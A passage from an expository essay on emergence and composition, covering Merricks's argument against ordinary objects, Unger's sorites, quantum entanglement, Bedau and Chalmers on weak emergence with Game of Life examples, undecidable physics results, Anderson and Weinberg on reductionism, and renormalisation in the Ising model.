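2. The baseball is causally irrelevant to whether they do so. It is not one of the atoms, it does not act as their partner, it does not make them shatter the window, and they do not make it shatter the window.
3. The shattering is not overdetermined. It does not have two separate causes, each enough on its own.
4. Therefore the baseball, if it exists, does not shatter the window.
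5. The same reasoning applies to anything else a baseball might cause, so baseballs cause nothing.
6. If baseballs existed, they would cause something.
7. Therefore there are no baseballs.

Overdetermination sometimes happens, as when two children throw rocks that hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it. But such cases are rare, and if two rocks hit every broken window, people would look for an explanation. Merricks's principle is that, other things being equal, one should not accept a theory on which overdetermination happens systematically, and a real baseball would overdetermine everything it caused. Kim's better-known argument about mental causes has a similar form but concerns properties rather than objects.

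One objection to the first step is that the ball does something its atoms cannot do. The philosopher Jonathan Lowe argued that a statue has a mass and a momentum that none of its atoms has, and therefore a causal power of its own. Merricks answered in *Replies* (2003) that the supposed object made up of Lowe's left foot and the Eiffel Tower also has a mass that neither part has, yet it causes nothing that its parts don't already cause. This reply is convincing, and it applies to much of what counts as emergent in the broad sense. For example, a brain weighs more than any of its neurons but presses on a scale no harder than all of them together.

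The third step is the weak one. Two rocks are separate causes because either child could have thrown without the other. A ball and its atoms are not separate in that way, since nobody can throw one without the other. Two rocks hitting every window seemed wrong largely because it would be a coincidence, but it is no coincidence that a ball and its atoms always arrive together. Sider rejected Merricks's principle against systematic overdetermination altogether. Still, a defender of Merricks can appeal to simplicity rather than coincidence. If the atoms fully explain the broken window, there is no need to believe in a ball as well.

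Amie Thomasson (2007), in *Ordinary Objects*, denies that the ball is something extra to believe in. She argues that people who use the word "baseball" associate it with conditions for when it applies, and that atoms arranged in the right way are enough to meet them. If such atoms shattered the window, it follows that a baseball did, so someone who makes both statements is not reporting two causes. Similarly, someone who buys a left glove and the matching right glove has bought a pair of gloves, but has not made a third purchase.

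Merricks thinks that "there are statues" is true only if the atoms also compose one thing. Thomasson's supporters answer that the word "thing" has conditions of use too, and that atoms arranged statuewise meet them. The two sides agree about where every atom is and what it does, but disagree about whether there is a further fact about composition, and no experiment could settle that.

Merricks accepts that looking cannot settle whether statues exist in addition to their atoms, and he bases a second argument on this. Nobody who hears barking and creaking concludes that the neighbour's dog and a tree make up a single object, because the dog and the tree would make those sounds anyway. Likewise, he says, atoms arranged statuewise would produce the same experiences whether or not there were statues, so those experiences are no evidence that a statue exists in addition to its atoms. He concludes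 that a belief in statues needs philosophical support. This follows if a statue is something more than its arranged atoms, but on Thomasson's account it is not, so seeing the arranged atoms is enough to support the belief.

### Why Merricks keeps persons

By the same reasoning there should be no people, since a person's atoms seem to do whatever the person does. In *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, Cian Dorr (2002) pointed out that replacing "baseball" with "human organism" in the premise gives an argument against human organisms. Merricks rejects this argument, holding that people cause things by having conscious mental states, and that the arrangement of a person's atoms does not determine whether those atoms compose a conscious being.

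Merricks uses a thought experiment to argue that consciousness does not supervene on atoms and their relations. His atoms other than those in his left index finger do not compose a conscious being now, he says, because then there would be two conscious beings in his chair. If he lost the finger and the other atoms stayed exactly as they were, they would compose Merricks, who is conscious. The same atoms in the same arrangement would then compose a conscious being in one case but not in the other. He takes being conscious to depend only on what a thing is like in itself, not on its surroundings, so he does not count the presence or absence of the finger as a relevant difference.

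Sider answers that the atoms remaining after a person loses a finger already had almost everything consciousness requires. On his view, a thing is conscious only if it is not part of a larger thing of the same sort, and losing the finger removes the larger thing. Merricks replies that his chair would then hold millions of near-persons, each differing from him by an atom or so, and that he could not be sure he was the real person among them. But if the near-persons have no inner life, a single atom in a finger makes the difference between having an adult's mind and having no mind.

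To exempt people from his argument, Merricks denies that the microphysical world is causally closed, so he has to say that some events among atoms have causes other than atoms. Physicalists cannot accept this, so a physicalist who accepts the argument about baseballs must find another reason to believe in people or deny that they exist too. In effect, Merricks makes strong emergence the test for whether a composite object exists. He is confident that conscious beings pass and that baseballs, statues and planets fail, and he is agnostic about whether any other composite without consciousness passes.

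### Removing one atom at a time

Peter Unger, another American philosopher, argued in the late 1970s that ordinary things, including people, do not exist. *What Won't Escape Sorites Arguments* quotes his argument about a swizzle stick, a small stick for stirring drinks. If anything is a swizzle stick, it consists of more than one atom but only a finite number. Gently removing one atom from a swizzle stick always leaves a swizzle stick. But repeating this enough times leaves a single atom, which should still be a swizzle stick by the second premise but cannot be one by the first. Unger kept both premises and concluded that there had never been a swizzle stick.

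In *Why There Are No People*, Unger made a broader argument using an invented word, "nacknick". Suppose a teacher shows pupils a typical nacknick and an object that is not one, and tells them that tiny differences in shape never matter. A series of a billion tiny steps connects the two objects, so the instructions contradict themselves and nothing can be a nacknick. Unger thought that words such as "stone" and "person" were defective in the same way.

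He was therefore not a mereological nihilist. He allowed that there may be a physical object with exactly the size and shape of the supposed table, and denied only that it is a table. His argument is about what a word applies to, whereas Merricks's is about whether there is any single object there at all.

The premise about removing an atom is open to doubt. On one common account of vague words, "stone" has many candidate meanings, each with an exact cut-off, and usage does not choose between them. Under each meaning, there is some atom whose removal would stop the object being a stone, so the premise is false, although nobody can say which atom it is. Unger's defenders reply that this only moves the sharp line, putting it between the cases where "this is a stone" is true and those where it is neither true nor false. But Unger's reasoning would also prove that nobody is tall, if losing a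 millimetre never makes a tall person stop being tall. This gives us more reason to doubt the premise than to conclude that there are no tall people.

### Particles that do not divide neatly

Nihilists and their opponents mostly agree that there are particles, each in its own state, and disagree about whether those particles compose anything. Quantum mechanics casts doubt on the assumption that each particle has its own state. Physicists describe two particles with a single wave function, which gives the probabilities of finding them in various places. When this function is a product of one function for each particle, each particle has a complete state of its own. Usually it is not such a product, so Ψ(x₁, x₂) ≠ Ψ₁(x₁)Ψ₂(x₂), and physicists call the particles entangled.

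The states of two electrons taken separately do not always determine the state of the pair. In two different entangled states, each electron taken alone has an even chance of being measured as spin "up" or "down" along any axis. Along the vertical axis, the two electrons always give opposite results in both states. Along a certain horizontal axis, they always give opposite results in one state and the same result in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics* contrasts this with classical physics, where the parts and their spatial relations generally do determine the whole.

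A table's properties therefore might not be derivable from a description of each particle on its own, even if physicists can derive them from the wave function of the whole. Shalizi noticed this ambiguity in the phrase "properties of the parts". The whole depends entirely on its parts and their relations if entanglement counts as a relation between particles, but not if only each particle's own state counts. Neither reading implies that the table contains an extra ingredient or that quantum theory cannot predict its properties.

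It is also unclear what the parts are. A hydrogen atom consists of an electron and a proton, which are entangled. But physicists can also divide the atom into the motion of its centre of mass and the motion of the electron and proton relative to each other, and these two subsystems are not entangled. Pasqualini and Fortin, in *Towards a Tensor Product Structure-Grounded Mereology*, conclude that what counts as a part of a quantum system depends on the chosen division, and that different divisions can be incompatible, whereas classical theories of part and whole assume that all divisions are compatible.

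Brenner uses a similar point in favour of nihilism. Physicists treat sunlight sometimes as photons and sometimes as electromagnetic waves, depending on which is more useful. Brenner finds it implausible that human convenience decides what sunlight is made of, so he prefers to say that nothing composes it. But the same objection applies to photons, which also appear in one description and not the other. A nihilist needs simples that do not depend on a choice of description. One option is to treat an entangled system as a single simple spread out in space. At the extreme, the whole universe would be the only object. This is still nihilism, since that object has no parts, but it means that a table is not an aggregation of anything.

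Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola write in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) that a quantum system in general "does not naturally decompose into distinct parts". In their account, separate objects appear when the wave function nearly factorises and each factor stays confined to a region small compared with the distances over which the forces change. The average positions and momenta then approximately follow Newton's laws. Heavy objects tend to meet these conditions, but electrons inside atoms do not. A table is an aggregation of legs and a top in this approximate sense, and each leg moves much as a separate classical body would. The electrons that hold a leg together are parts of it only under one of several possible divisions, and their separate states do not together determine the state of the leg.

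## Weak emergence and the need to simulate

A person can believe that a table is nothing more than its particles and still be unable to predict what those particles will do next. The particles and their laws can determine the answer to a question about the table even if finding that answer takes an enormous amount of work. The two best-known definitions of weak emergence both start from this difficulty, but only one of them depends on who is trying to find the answer.

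In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers (2002) calls a macro phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the micro level. Whether a phenomenon counts can therefore depend on the observer, since a pattern that surprises a beginner may be what an expert expected. Chalmers accepted this, and attached to the paper a note he wrote in 1990 as a graduate student, in which he called emergence "a psychological property". One example in the note is a computer operating system that overloads when about 35 people are using it. The overload follows from how the system works, but nobody wrote the number 35 into the design.

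Mark Bedau wanted a definition of emergence that did not depend on anyone's expectations. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he called a macro state weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's micro rule and its initial and external conditions, but only by simulation. To simulate is to apply the micro rule to the parts step by step until the macro state appears. Any derivation that skips the steps is a shortcut. For example, the formula for an ideal pendulum gives the bob's position an hour from now without calculating the swings in between.

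Bedau's definition of weak emergence depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found one. Broad's archangel, with his unlimited mathematical ability, could predict every weakly emergent fact, but he would have to go through the same steps as a computer, only faster. Bedau therefore treats weak and strong emergence as mutually exclusive, whereas Chalmers holds that a strongly emergent phenomenon will usually be weakly emergent too, because it is unexpected.

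### The Game of Life

Both philosophers use the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours and either alive or dead. At every step all the cells update at once, following two rules that are the game's only laws. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

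A glider is a pattern of five living cells. The table follows one through four steps.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ·■·· | ···· | ···· | ···· | ···· |
| Row 2 | ··■· | ■·■· | ··■· | ·■·· | ··■· |
| Row 3 | ■■■· | ·■■· | ■·■· | ··■■ | ···■ |
| Row 4 | ···· | ·■·· | ·■■· | ·■■· | ·■■■ |

At the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row die because each has only one living neighbour. Two dead cells come alive because each touches exactly three living ones. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so the next four steps must shift it by the same amount. We can therefore work out, without simulating every step, that after four million steps the glider will be a million cells to the right and a million down, provided nothing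 gets in its way.

Chalmers cites gliders as a clear case of weak emergence, since a person who has read only the rules would not expect them. By Bedau's definition, the later position of a lone glider is not weakly emergent, because it can be predicted without simulating each step. But simulation is usually the only way to find out whether a jumble of living cells will produce a glider. Bedau ran two random starting patterns, and a glider was emerging from one after 26 steps, while the other had produced none after 115.

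The R-pentomino also has five living cells: three in a vertical line, one to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell. It throws out debris and gliders, and nobody has found a formula that predicts them. Some patterns in the game grow forever, and the only known way to find out whether this one does is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into small patterns that stay still or blink, scattered over an area of 51 by 109 cells, while its gliders keep travelling away.

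Some facts about the R-pentomino can be worked out without simulating every step. A pattern in Life can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, and the R-pentomino starts inside a three-by-three square, so after 1,103 steps it must lie within a square 2,209 cells wide. Nobody needs to simulate step 1,104 onwards either. A two-by-two block of living cells, for example, never changes if left alone, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two.

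In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau (2002) changed the rules of the Game of Life to show when behaviour is weakly emergent. Under one rule, a dead cell comes alive whenever it has at least one living neighbour, and living cells never die. A single living cell then grows into a square with sides of 2n + 1 cells after n steps, so after 100 steps there are 40,401 living cells. The cells interact, but so simply that a formula can replace the simulation. Under another rule, a cell is alive at the next step only when exactly two of its neighbours are alive now, and almost any starting pattern spreads into a disordered, constantly changing one. After watching a few runs, one can confidently predict this disorder, but Bedau still counts its exact form as weakly emergent. He also counts the growth itself, since people learned of it by observation and did not derive it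 from the rule.

Bedau admitted that he had no proof that there is no shortcut for predicting the R-pentomino's fate, but he thought the evidence was good enough, much as it is for other empirical claims. Single cases also raise a logical difficulty, because a program that just prints "1,103" gives the right answer without simulating anything. The claim that there is no shortcut therefore has to be about methods that work for many starting patterns.

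### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule must give a result for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Depending on the rule, the row becomes uniform, repeats itself, looks random, or mixes order with randomness. Wolfram thought that in the last two cases nobody can find the outcome in fewer steps than the row itself takes to reach it. He called such processes computationally irreducible, and Bedau equates this with weak emergence.

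A pattern that looks random is not necessarily irreducible, however. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Over two steps, the cell's own original colour enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so the cell is black if exactly one of the cells two places away was black at the start. The same reasoning gives four places for four steps, eight for eight, and so on with each further doubling. The colour of a cell after 1,024 steps therefore depends only on the starting colours of the two cells 1,024 places away.

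Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2022) that computational irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. He objects that Wolfram never precisely defined "as many steps", and he examines several possible definitions.

One way to define irreducibility is to compare how fast the work grows under different methods. Suppose a bacterium and all its descendants divide once per generation. A program that adds one for every division needs 1,048,575 additions to count the bacteria after 20 generations. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 20 doublings, and repeated squaring reaches 2²⁰ in five multiplications. The first program is therefore reducible. A program would be irreducible if no other method could get the same result with work that grows more slowly. But such comparisons hold only in the long run. Tabatabaei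 Ghomi describes a program that is eventually far faster than the first one but slower for roughly the first ten generations. An irreducible process might therefore still be predictable over a short period.

The theory of computation offers another way to make the idea precise. Some of Wolfram's rows can carry out any calculation that a computer can, and no single method can determine for every such row whether it will ever halt. There may still be many methods that each work for a broad class of cases.

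Irreducibility can also disappear when we don't need every detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2006 that some irreducible rows follow a simple, predictable rule when one merges neighbouring cells into larger blocks, a form of coarse-graining.

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma. If "derivable" means derivable with perfect accuracy, no real system has a shortcut, and everything is emergent. If it means derivable well enough for scientific purposes, irreducibility does not rule out shortcuts, and what counts as well enough depends on who is asking.

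Bedau has a partial answer to the charge that everything would be emergent. He asks what follows from complete micro facts, so measurement errors don't matter, and the ideal pendulum has an exact shortcut. But a real pendulum consists of atoms, and no exact formula gives its position an hour later from their states. Whether it is weakly emergent therefore depends on which parts one starts from, and Bedau accepts that weak emergence is relative to a choice of levels. The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. People who want to know whether traffic will jam need only a rough answer, and Wolfram's idea doesn't rule out a shortcut to one.

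### Undecidable questions about matter

No general method, however long it runs, can determine for every pattern in the Game of Life whether it will ever settle down. This follows from two results. Conway proved that streams of gliders can act as signals in a circuit, and that the Game of Life can contain a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Alan Turing had shown that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict the second program's own behaviour and then did the opposite.

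Mile Gu, Christian Weedbrook and colleagues extended this result to a model of magnets in *More Really is Different* (2008). In an Ising lattice, each point on a grid has a spin of 0 or 1, and the energy depends on the spins of neighbouring points. Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement performs a logical operation, and joined the blocks in a repeating pattern so that each layer represents one time step of a system like Wolfram's rows. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting row. In its lowest-energy state, the whole lattice contains the complete history of a computation.

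They then added larger blocks whose spins are all 0 or all 1 depending on the signal that reaches them, so the magnetisation (the proportion of spins in state 1) depends on the outcome of the computation. No general method can therefore calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions. Gu and colleagues concluded that a "theory of everything" about microscopic interactions might not be enough to explain macroscopic order.

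Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for quantum systems. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a system's lowest state and the next one up. In a gapped material this difference stays above some fixed amount however large the sample is, whereas a gapless one has a continuous range of energies starting right at the bottom. Cubitt and colleagues constructed a family of two-dimensional materials, one for each whole number n, with simple interactions between neighbouring particles. The material is gapped if a certain Turing machine halts on the input n and gapless if it does not. The construction works roughly as follows:

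1. The lowest-energy state of a line of particles encodes every step of the machine's computation, and the halting step costs a little extra energy.
2. This extra cost would fade away in a large sample, so a never-repeating pattern of tiles marks out squares of ever larger sizes, each with its own copy of the computation.
3. If the machine halts, every square big enough for it to finish adds to the energy. The number of such squares grows with the area, so the total energy rises without limit. If the machine never halts, the energy does not rise above zero.
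4. The material also has one separate state with zero energy, and the computing states carry a continuous range of energies with them. If the machine halts, these states end up far above the separate state, which leaves a gap. If it does not, the continuous range reaches down to the bottom.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the undecidability result to chains of particles, but *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidable behaviour is unstable in one dimension.

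These proofs apply only to infinite systems. A ten-by-ten Ising lattice has 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 10³⁰, and a computer could check them all given enough time. For a finite quantum sample, the energies come from a finite table of numbers, and a computer can calculate the gap to any accuracy. Real magnets are finite, but physicists use the infinite limit because phase transitions are perfectly sharp only there. The proofs still matter for finite calculations, because a sample too small for the machine to finish looks the same whether or not the machine would eventually halt. Calculations on larger and larger samples may therefore never reveal which kind of material it is.

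Whether the gaps of these materials are still "derivable in principle" depends on what that phrase means. Each material either has a gap or does not, and its interactions determine which. Cubitt and colleagues also stress that particular cases may be solvable. But for any consistent set of mathematical axioms that a computer could list, there are materials for which those axioms can neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists. Taken literally, Chalmers's criterion for strong emergence, that nobody could deduce the macro truths even in principle, might seem to cover such materials.

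Accepting that verdict would be odd, because strong emergence is supposed to require new laws of nature, and these materials obey the model's ordinary laws throughout. Chalmers himself distinguishes between deducing macro facts from micro laws and deducing them from all the micro facts. A being who knew the state of every spin in the infinite lattice could get the magnetisation just by averaging the spins. So the results are best read as showing that the micro facts can fix a macro fact that no finite calculation from the laws can reach. They refute the idea that a computer could in principle work out whatever physics fixes, at least for infinite systems, but they do not refute physicalism.

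### Long sums and temperature

Adding up a million shop receipts takes 999,999 additions. If the amounts follow no pattern there is no shortcut, yet nobody calls the total emergent. Bedau's 2002 definition excludes it because he added the condition that a weakly emergent property must be of a kind the parts cannot have, and the total and each receipt are both amounts of money. But a similar example meets this condition: finding which receipt takes the running total past a million pounds. No single receipt has a running total, and the only way to find the answer is to add the receipts in order.

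Bedau could reply that receipts do not affect one another, whereas cells in the Game of Life do. That seems right, but then a long derivation is not enough for emergence. He also faces the opposite complaint, that interacting parts are too common. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor remarked that a knife's ability to slice bread is not what emergentists have in mind, and Bedau granted that this ability might well be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules. This did not trouble him, because he thought weak emergence was widespread and often dull, and that scientists have to find the interesting cases.

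Temperature raises the opposite problem. Textbooks treat it as emergent, but anyone who knew the molecules' speeds could derive it by taking an average. For a simple gas in a sealed, insulated flask, even tomorrow's temperature is easy to find, because the total energy is conserved and the average stays the same. Following one molecule until tomorrow, however, would take a vast simulation. Bedau would call temperature a resultant property, like the roundness of a circle. None of the points on a circle is round, but the roundness follows at once from their all being the same distance from the centre. The answer is less stable under Chalmers's definition, because the link between heat and motion was once surprising and is now taught in schools.

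Neither definition of weak emergence therefore matches how scientists generally use the word. Carroll and Parola's classification covers both kinds of case because it distinguishes compressible micro-to-macro maps, such as averages, from incompressible ones.

### The independence that weak emergence allows

Bedau thinks that weakly emergent things are nothing over and above their parts. A pattern in the Game of Life consists of cells, and its cells cause all of its effects by following the rules. But he thinks that some of these patterns have a real independence in how we explain them, and he illustrates this with two streams of six gliders.

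In one case, an irregular heap of live cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation is the history of each cell, and if people find it useful to talk about "the stream", that is because they cannot keep track of all the cells. In the other case, the gliders come from a glider gun, a pattern that emits a new glider at regular intervals, 46 steps in Bedau's example. This stream has a further explanation, which a list of what each cell did leaves out. The gun would have produced the same stream if something had destroyed the first six gliders, and guns built from quite different arrangements of cells produce such streams too.

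Bedau makes the same point with the example of a transport strike that makes a whole office late for work. Each worker is stuck behind particular cars, and the histories of those cars together fully explain the delay. But everyone would still have been late if different cars had been on the road, because the strike had pushed traffic above the density at which it jams. Bedau holds that this macro explanation describes an objective structure in the world, and is not just a convenience for people who can't track every car.

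The glider example may seem circular, since "any other gun would have done the same" is true partly because a gun is by definition something that emits gliders. The traffic example is stronger, because one can measure the density of cars without knowing whether they are jammed. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a broader objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who defines weak emergence by causal powers instead. She argued that a definition based on what one can derive can only concern knowledge. Bedau replies that whether a short derivation exists is a mathematical fact, like whether a number is prime, and does not depend on anyone's abilities.

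That reply defends the objectivity of his definition, but the independence he describes seems to come from multiple realisability. The traffic explanation works because many arrangements of cars lead to the same jam. Temperature also has this feature, although it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, and the accidental stream of gliders is weakly emergent without it. Once someone recognises a pattern as a glider gun, they can predict its output without simulating another step, as long as nothing disturbs it.

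## Emergence in physics

Some large-scale laws in physics hold for substances made of different particles with different forces between them, so these laws depend much less on small-scale detail than the output of a glider gun does. Physicists who call such behaviour emergent do not usually mean that small-scale laws fail to explain it.

### Anderson's claim and Weinberg's reply

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that the same fundamental laws control all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from those laws. He arranged the sciences in a rough hierarchy, from particle physics to many-body physics (the study of large numbers of interacting particles), chemistry, molecular biology and so on up to the social sciences. Whatever one science studies obeys the laws of the science below it, but scientists need new laws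 and concepts at each level. Anderson thought that finding them takes as much creativity as particle physics does.

In Anderson's own field, for example, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity about thirty years before anyone did. Anderson was objecting to the view that only particle physicists do fundamental research while everyone else works out the consequences.

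The particle physicist Steven Weinberg answered Anderson during a dispute over funding for the Superconducting Super Collider. In 1987 the United States government wanted to build this particle accelerator, which would be 53 miles around and cost 4.4 billion dollars. The two physicists testified to Congress on opposite sides. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, Weinberg (1987) described explanations as arrows. For example, Newton's laws of motion and gravity explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and not the other way round. He argued that if one starts anywhere in science and keeps asking why, the answers always lead down to the physics of very small things.

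Weinberg considered reductionism a fact about nature, not a rule for how scientists should work. He agreed with Anderson that higher levels need new concepts. Tracking every molecule in a glass of water, for example, would produce a huge amount of data, none of it labelled "turbulence" or "temperature". He also did not expect discoveries in particle physics to help people who study solids. He admitted that he could not say exactly what "explain" means. In formal logic any two true laws imply each other, so logic alone does not show which law explains the other.

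In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, Weinberg distinguished two doctrines called "reductionism". Petty reductionism holds that things behave as they do because of their constituents. It works for the hardness of diamond, which comes from how carbon atoms fit together, but he thought it often fails and was not worth defending fiercely. Grand reductionism holds that, historical accidents aside, all of nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws. A forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but no law of weather is independent of physics.

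Anderson and Weinberg therefore disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Anderson's claim about what people can work out from the fundamental laws is compatible with Weinberg's claim about why the higher-level laws are true. They still disagreed about whether research closer to the source of Weinberg's arrows of explanation is more fundamental, and whether governments should spend more on it.

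### How a magnet breaks a symmetry

Anderson's main example of new behaviour at larger scales was broken symmetry. The Ising model, the grid of spins that Gu and colleagues used, shows what this means. Here each spin points either up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). The energy of an arrangement is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − B Σ sᵢ

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring spins. J is positive, so a pair that points the same way lowers the energy and a mismatched pair raises it. The second sum runs over all the spins, and B is an outside magnetic field. At temperature T, each arrangement has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), so arrangements with lower energy are more likely, especially when the magnet is cold.

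Without an outside field, flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged. This symmetry makes each mostly-up arrangement exactly as probable as its mostly-down mirror image, so the average magnetisation of any finite magnet should be zero. Yet a fridge magnet has a definite north pole, and according to Rizi it keeps its magnetism up to about 450 °C.

The magnet gets stuck because, to reverse itself without help, it would have to pass through arrangements with half its spins up and half down. In a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 spins, the boundary between the two halves cuts at least 100 neighbouring pairs, and each mismatched pair adds 2J of energy. At kT = 2J, a little under half the temperature at which the model loses its magnetism, any one of these arrangements is therefore less probable than a fully aligned one by a factor of at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. For a cube with sides ten times as long,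 the exponent is a hundred times larger.

Anderson followed a similar effect through molecules of increasing size. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics favour neither side of the base, and the nitrogen atom tunnels back and forth through it about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride should invert too, but so slowly that nobody had observed it. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never invert. In some crystals, positive and negative charge are slightly separated along one direction, and random jostling could not reverse them within the age of the universe. The symmetry therefore breaks gradually as the system grows, although the basic laws stay the same.

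### Universality

A magnet's magnetisation M shrinks as it warms towards its critical temperature T_c. Close to that temperature, it follows the rule

M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

where β is a number that physicists call a critical exponent. For the three-dimensional Ising model, β is about 0.326. This means that getting eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the magnetisation.

Fluids also have a critical point. At ordinary pressure, boiling water is far denser than the steam above it. The difference shrinks as the temperature and pressure rise, and disappears at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Near this point, the difference in density follows the same rule as the magnetisation, with the same exponent of about 0.326. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, including neon, oxygen and methane, on a common scale. They fell on nearly the same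 curve, which he fitted with an exponent of one third.

Physicists group systems with the same critical exponents into a universality class. The Ising model makes the match between magnets and fluids a little less surprising, since an "up" spin can stand for a cell that contains a molecule and a "down" spin for an empty cell. But real molecules do not sit on a grid, and the forces between water molecules are quite unlike those between the atoms of a magnet.

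The exponent β does depend on a few features, including the number of dimensions and the directions in which spins can point. It is 1/8 for a flat layer of Ising spins and about 0.37 for a three-dimensional magnet whose spins can point in any direction. Among three-dimensional magnets, only those with a single preferred axis share the exponent of fluids. An older theory, which replaced each particle's neighbours with their average effect, predicted 1/2 for all these systems.

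Universality is a problem for petty reductionism. The particular properties of water molecules do not explain the number 0.326, because xenon has the same value. Universality is not a problem for grand reductionism if physicists can use general laws to explain why these properties do not affect the number, and they use renormalisation to do this.

### One step of renormalisation

To renormalise a system is to describe it more coarsely, find the laws that the coarser description obeys, and repeat. Rizi illustrates the first part with a majority vote. Divide a grid into blocks of four spins, and replace each block with a single up spin if at least three of its spins are up, and otherwise with a down spin. In this example, dots separate the blocks:

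| Original spins | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| ↑ ↑ · ↓ ↑ | ↑ ↑ | ↑ |
| ↑ ↓ · ↑ ↑ | | |
| ↓ ↓ · ↑ ↑ | ↓ ↑ | |
| ↑ ↓ · ↑ ↓ | | |

The sixteen original spins have 65,536 possible arrangements, and the four block spins have only 16. In each block, five patterns produce an up spin and eleven produce a down spin, so 5 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 1,375 arrangements of the original spins give the result in the middle column. The vote discards the differences between these arrangements. The rule favours down spins because a tie counts as down. Physicists who need to preserve the magnet's symmetry can break ties at random or use blocks with an odd number of spins.

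The second part is to find out how the new spins interact. This is hard for a grid but easy for a single line of spins with no outside field, if one drops every other spin instead of taking a vote. Let K = J/kT, so that K is large when the magnet is cold. A spin s between neighbours a and b contributes a factor e^(Ks(a+b)) to the probability. Adding the cases s = +1 and s = −1 gives 2cosh(2K) if a and b agree, and 2 if they do not. The remaining spins therefore behave exactly like a line of spins with a new coupling K′, where

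e^(2K′) = cosh(2K)

If the coupling K starts at 1, the first three steps give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11, and K keeps shrinking towards zero. The same happens from any finite starting value. From far enough away the spins look independent of one another, so a line of spins can't be a permanent magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

In two or three dimensions, the coupling shrinks with each step if the magnet starts above its critical temperature and grows if it starts below. At the critical temperature, the steps lead to a fixed point, a description that further steps do not change. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) explains this in terms of the correlation length, roughly the distance over which spins influence one another. This length is infinite at the critical temperature, so the system looks the same at every scale.

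Different materials start with different interactions, but most of the differences shrink with each renormalization step, so all the materials in a universality class approach the same fixed point at their critical temperatures. Only a few differences grow, such as a small departure from the critical temperature or a weak external field, and their growth rates near the fixed point determine the critical exponent 0.326.

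### Carroll and Parola's test

Carroll and Parola define emergence in a way that does not depend on whether anyone finds the behaviour surprising. Suppose someone knows the complete micro state of a system and wants to predict its macro state tomorrow. They can let the micro state evolve and then coarse-grain the result, or coarse-grain today's micro state and then let the macro state evolve under a law of its own. If both routes give the same answer, the macro theory emerges from the micro theory. In symbols, where a is a micro state, Φ is the coarse-graining and E stands for evolution in time,

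Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

The two sides may agree only approximately, and only under certain conditions.

Two particles of equal mass move in the same direction along a line. One is initially at 0 metres and moving at 3 metres per second, and the other is at 4 metres and moving at 1 metre per second. Without forces between them, they would be at 3 and 5 metres after one second. Any such forces shift them by equal and opposite amounts, so their average position is still 4 metres. Coarse-graining first gives a centre of mass that starts at 2 metres, moves at 2 metres per second, and also reaches 4 metres after one second.

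The same reasoning applies to the Earth. The forces between its particles cancel, so only outside forces change its total momentum. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the Sun's total pull on its particles would equal its pull on a single particle of the same total mass at the centre. The Earth's slight bulge makes only a tiny difference. Astronomers can therefore describe the Earth by six numbers, three for its position and three for its momentum, and predict its orbit using the corresponding numbers for the Sun and the other planets.

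Most ways of discarding information fail this test. If astronomers kept the Earth's position but not its momentum, two Earths moving in opposite directions could have the same macro state, and no macro law could predict both futures. But a coarse-graining that assigns every micro state to a single macro state passes trivially, with a macro law under which nothing ever happens. Carroll and Parola have in mind theories that predict a great deal from little information, but they do not say how to measure this.

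They distinguish four types of emergence:

| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | Both routes agree, and the micro theory need not divide into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1, local | Each macro part also consists of a definite, local group of micro parts | The Earth's centre of mass |
| 2, nonlocal | The micro state fixes the macro state, but macro things or their interactions are not local | A treaty between countries |
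| 3, augmented | The macro theory includes variables that the micro state does not fix | Consciousness, on some theories |

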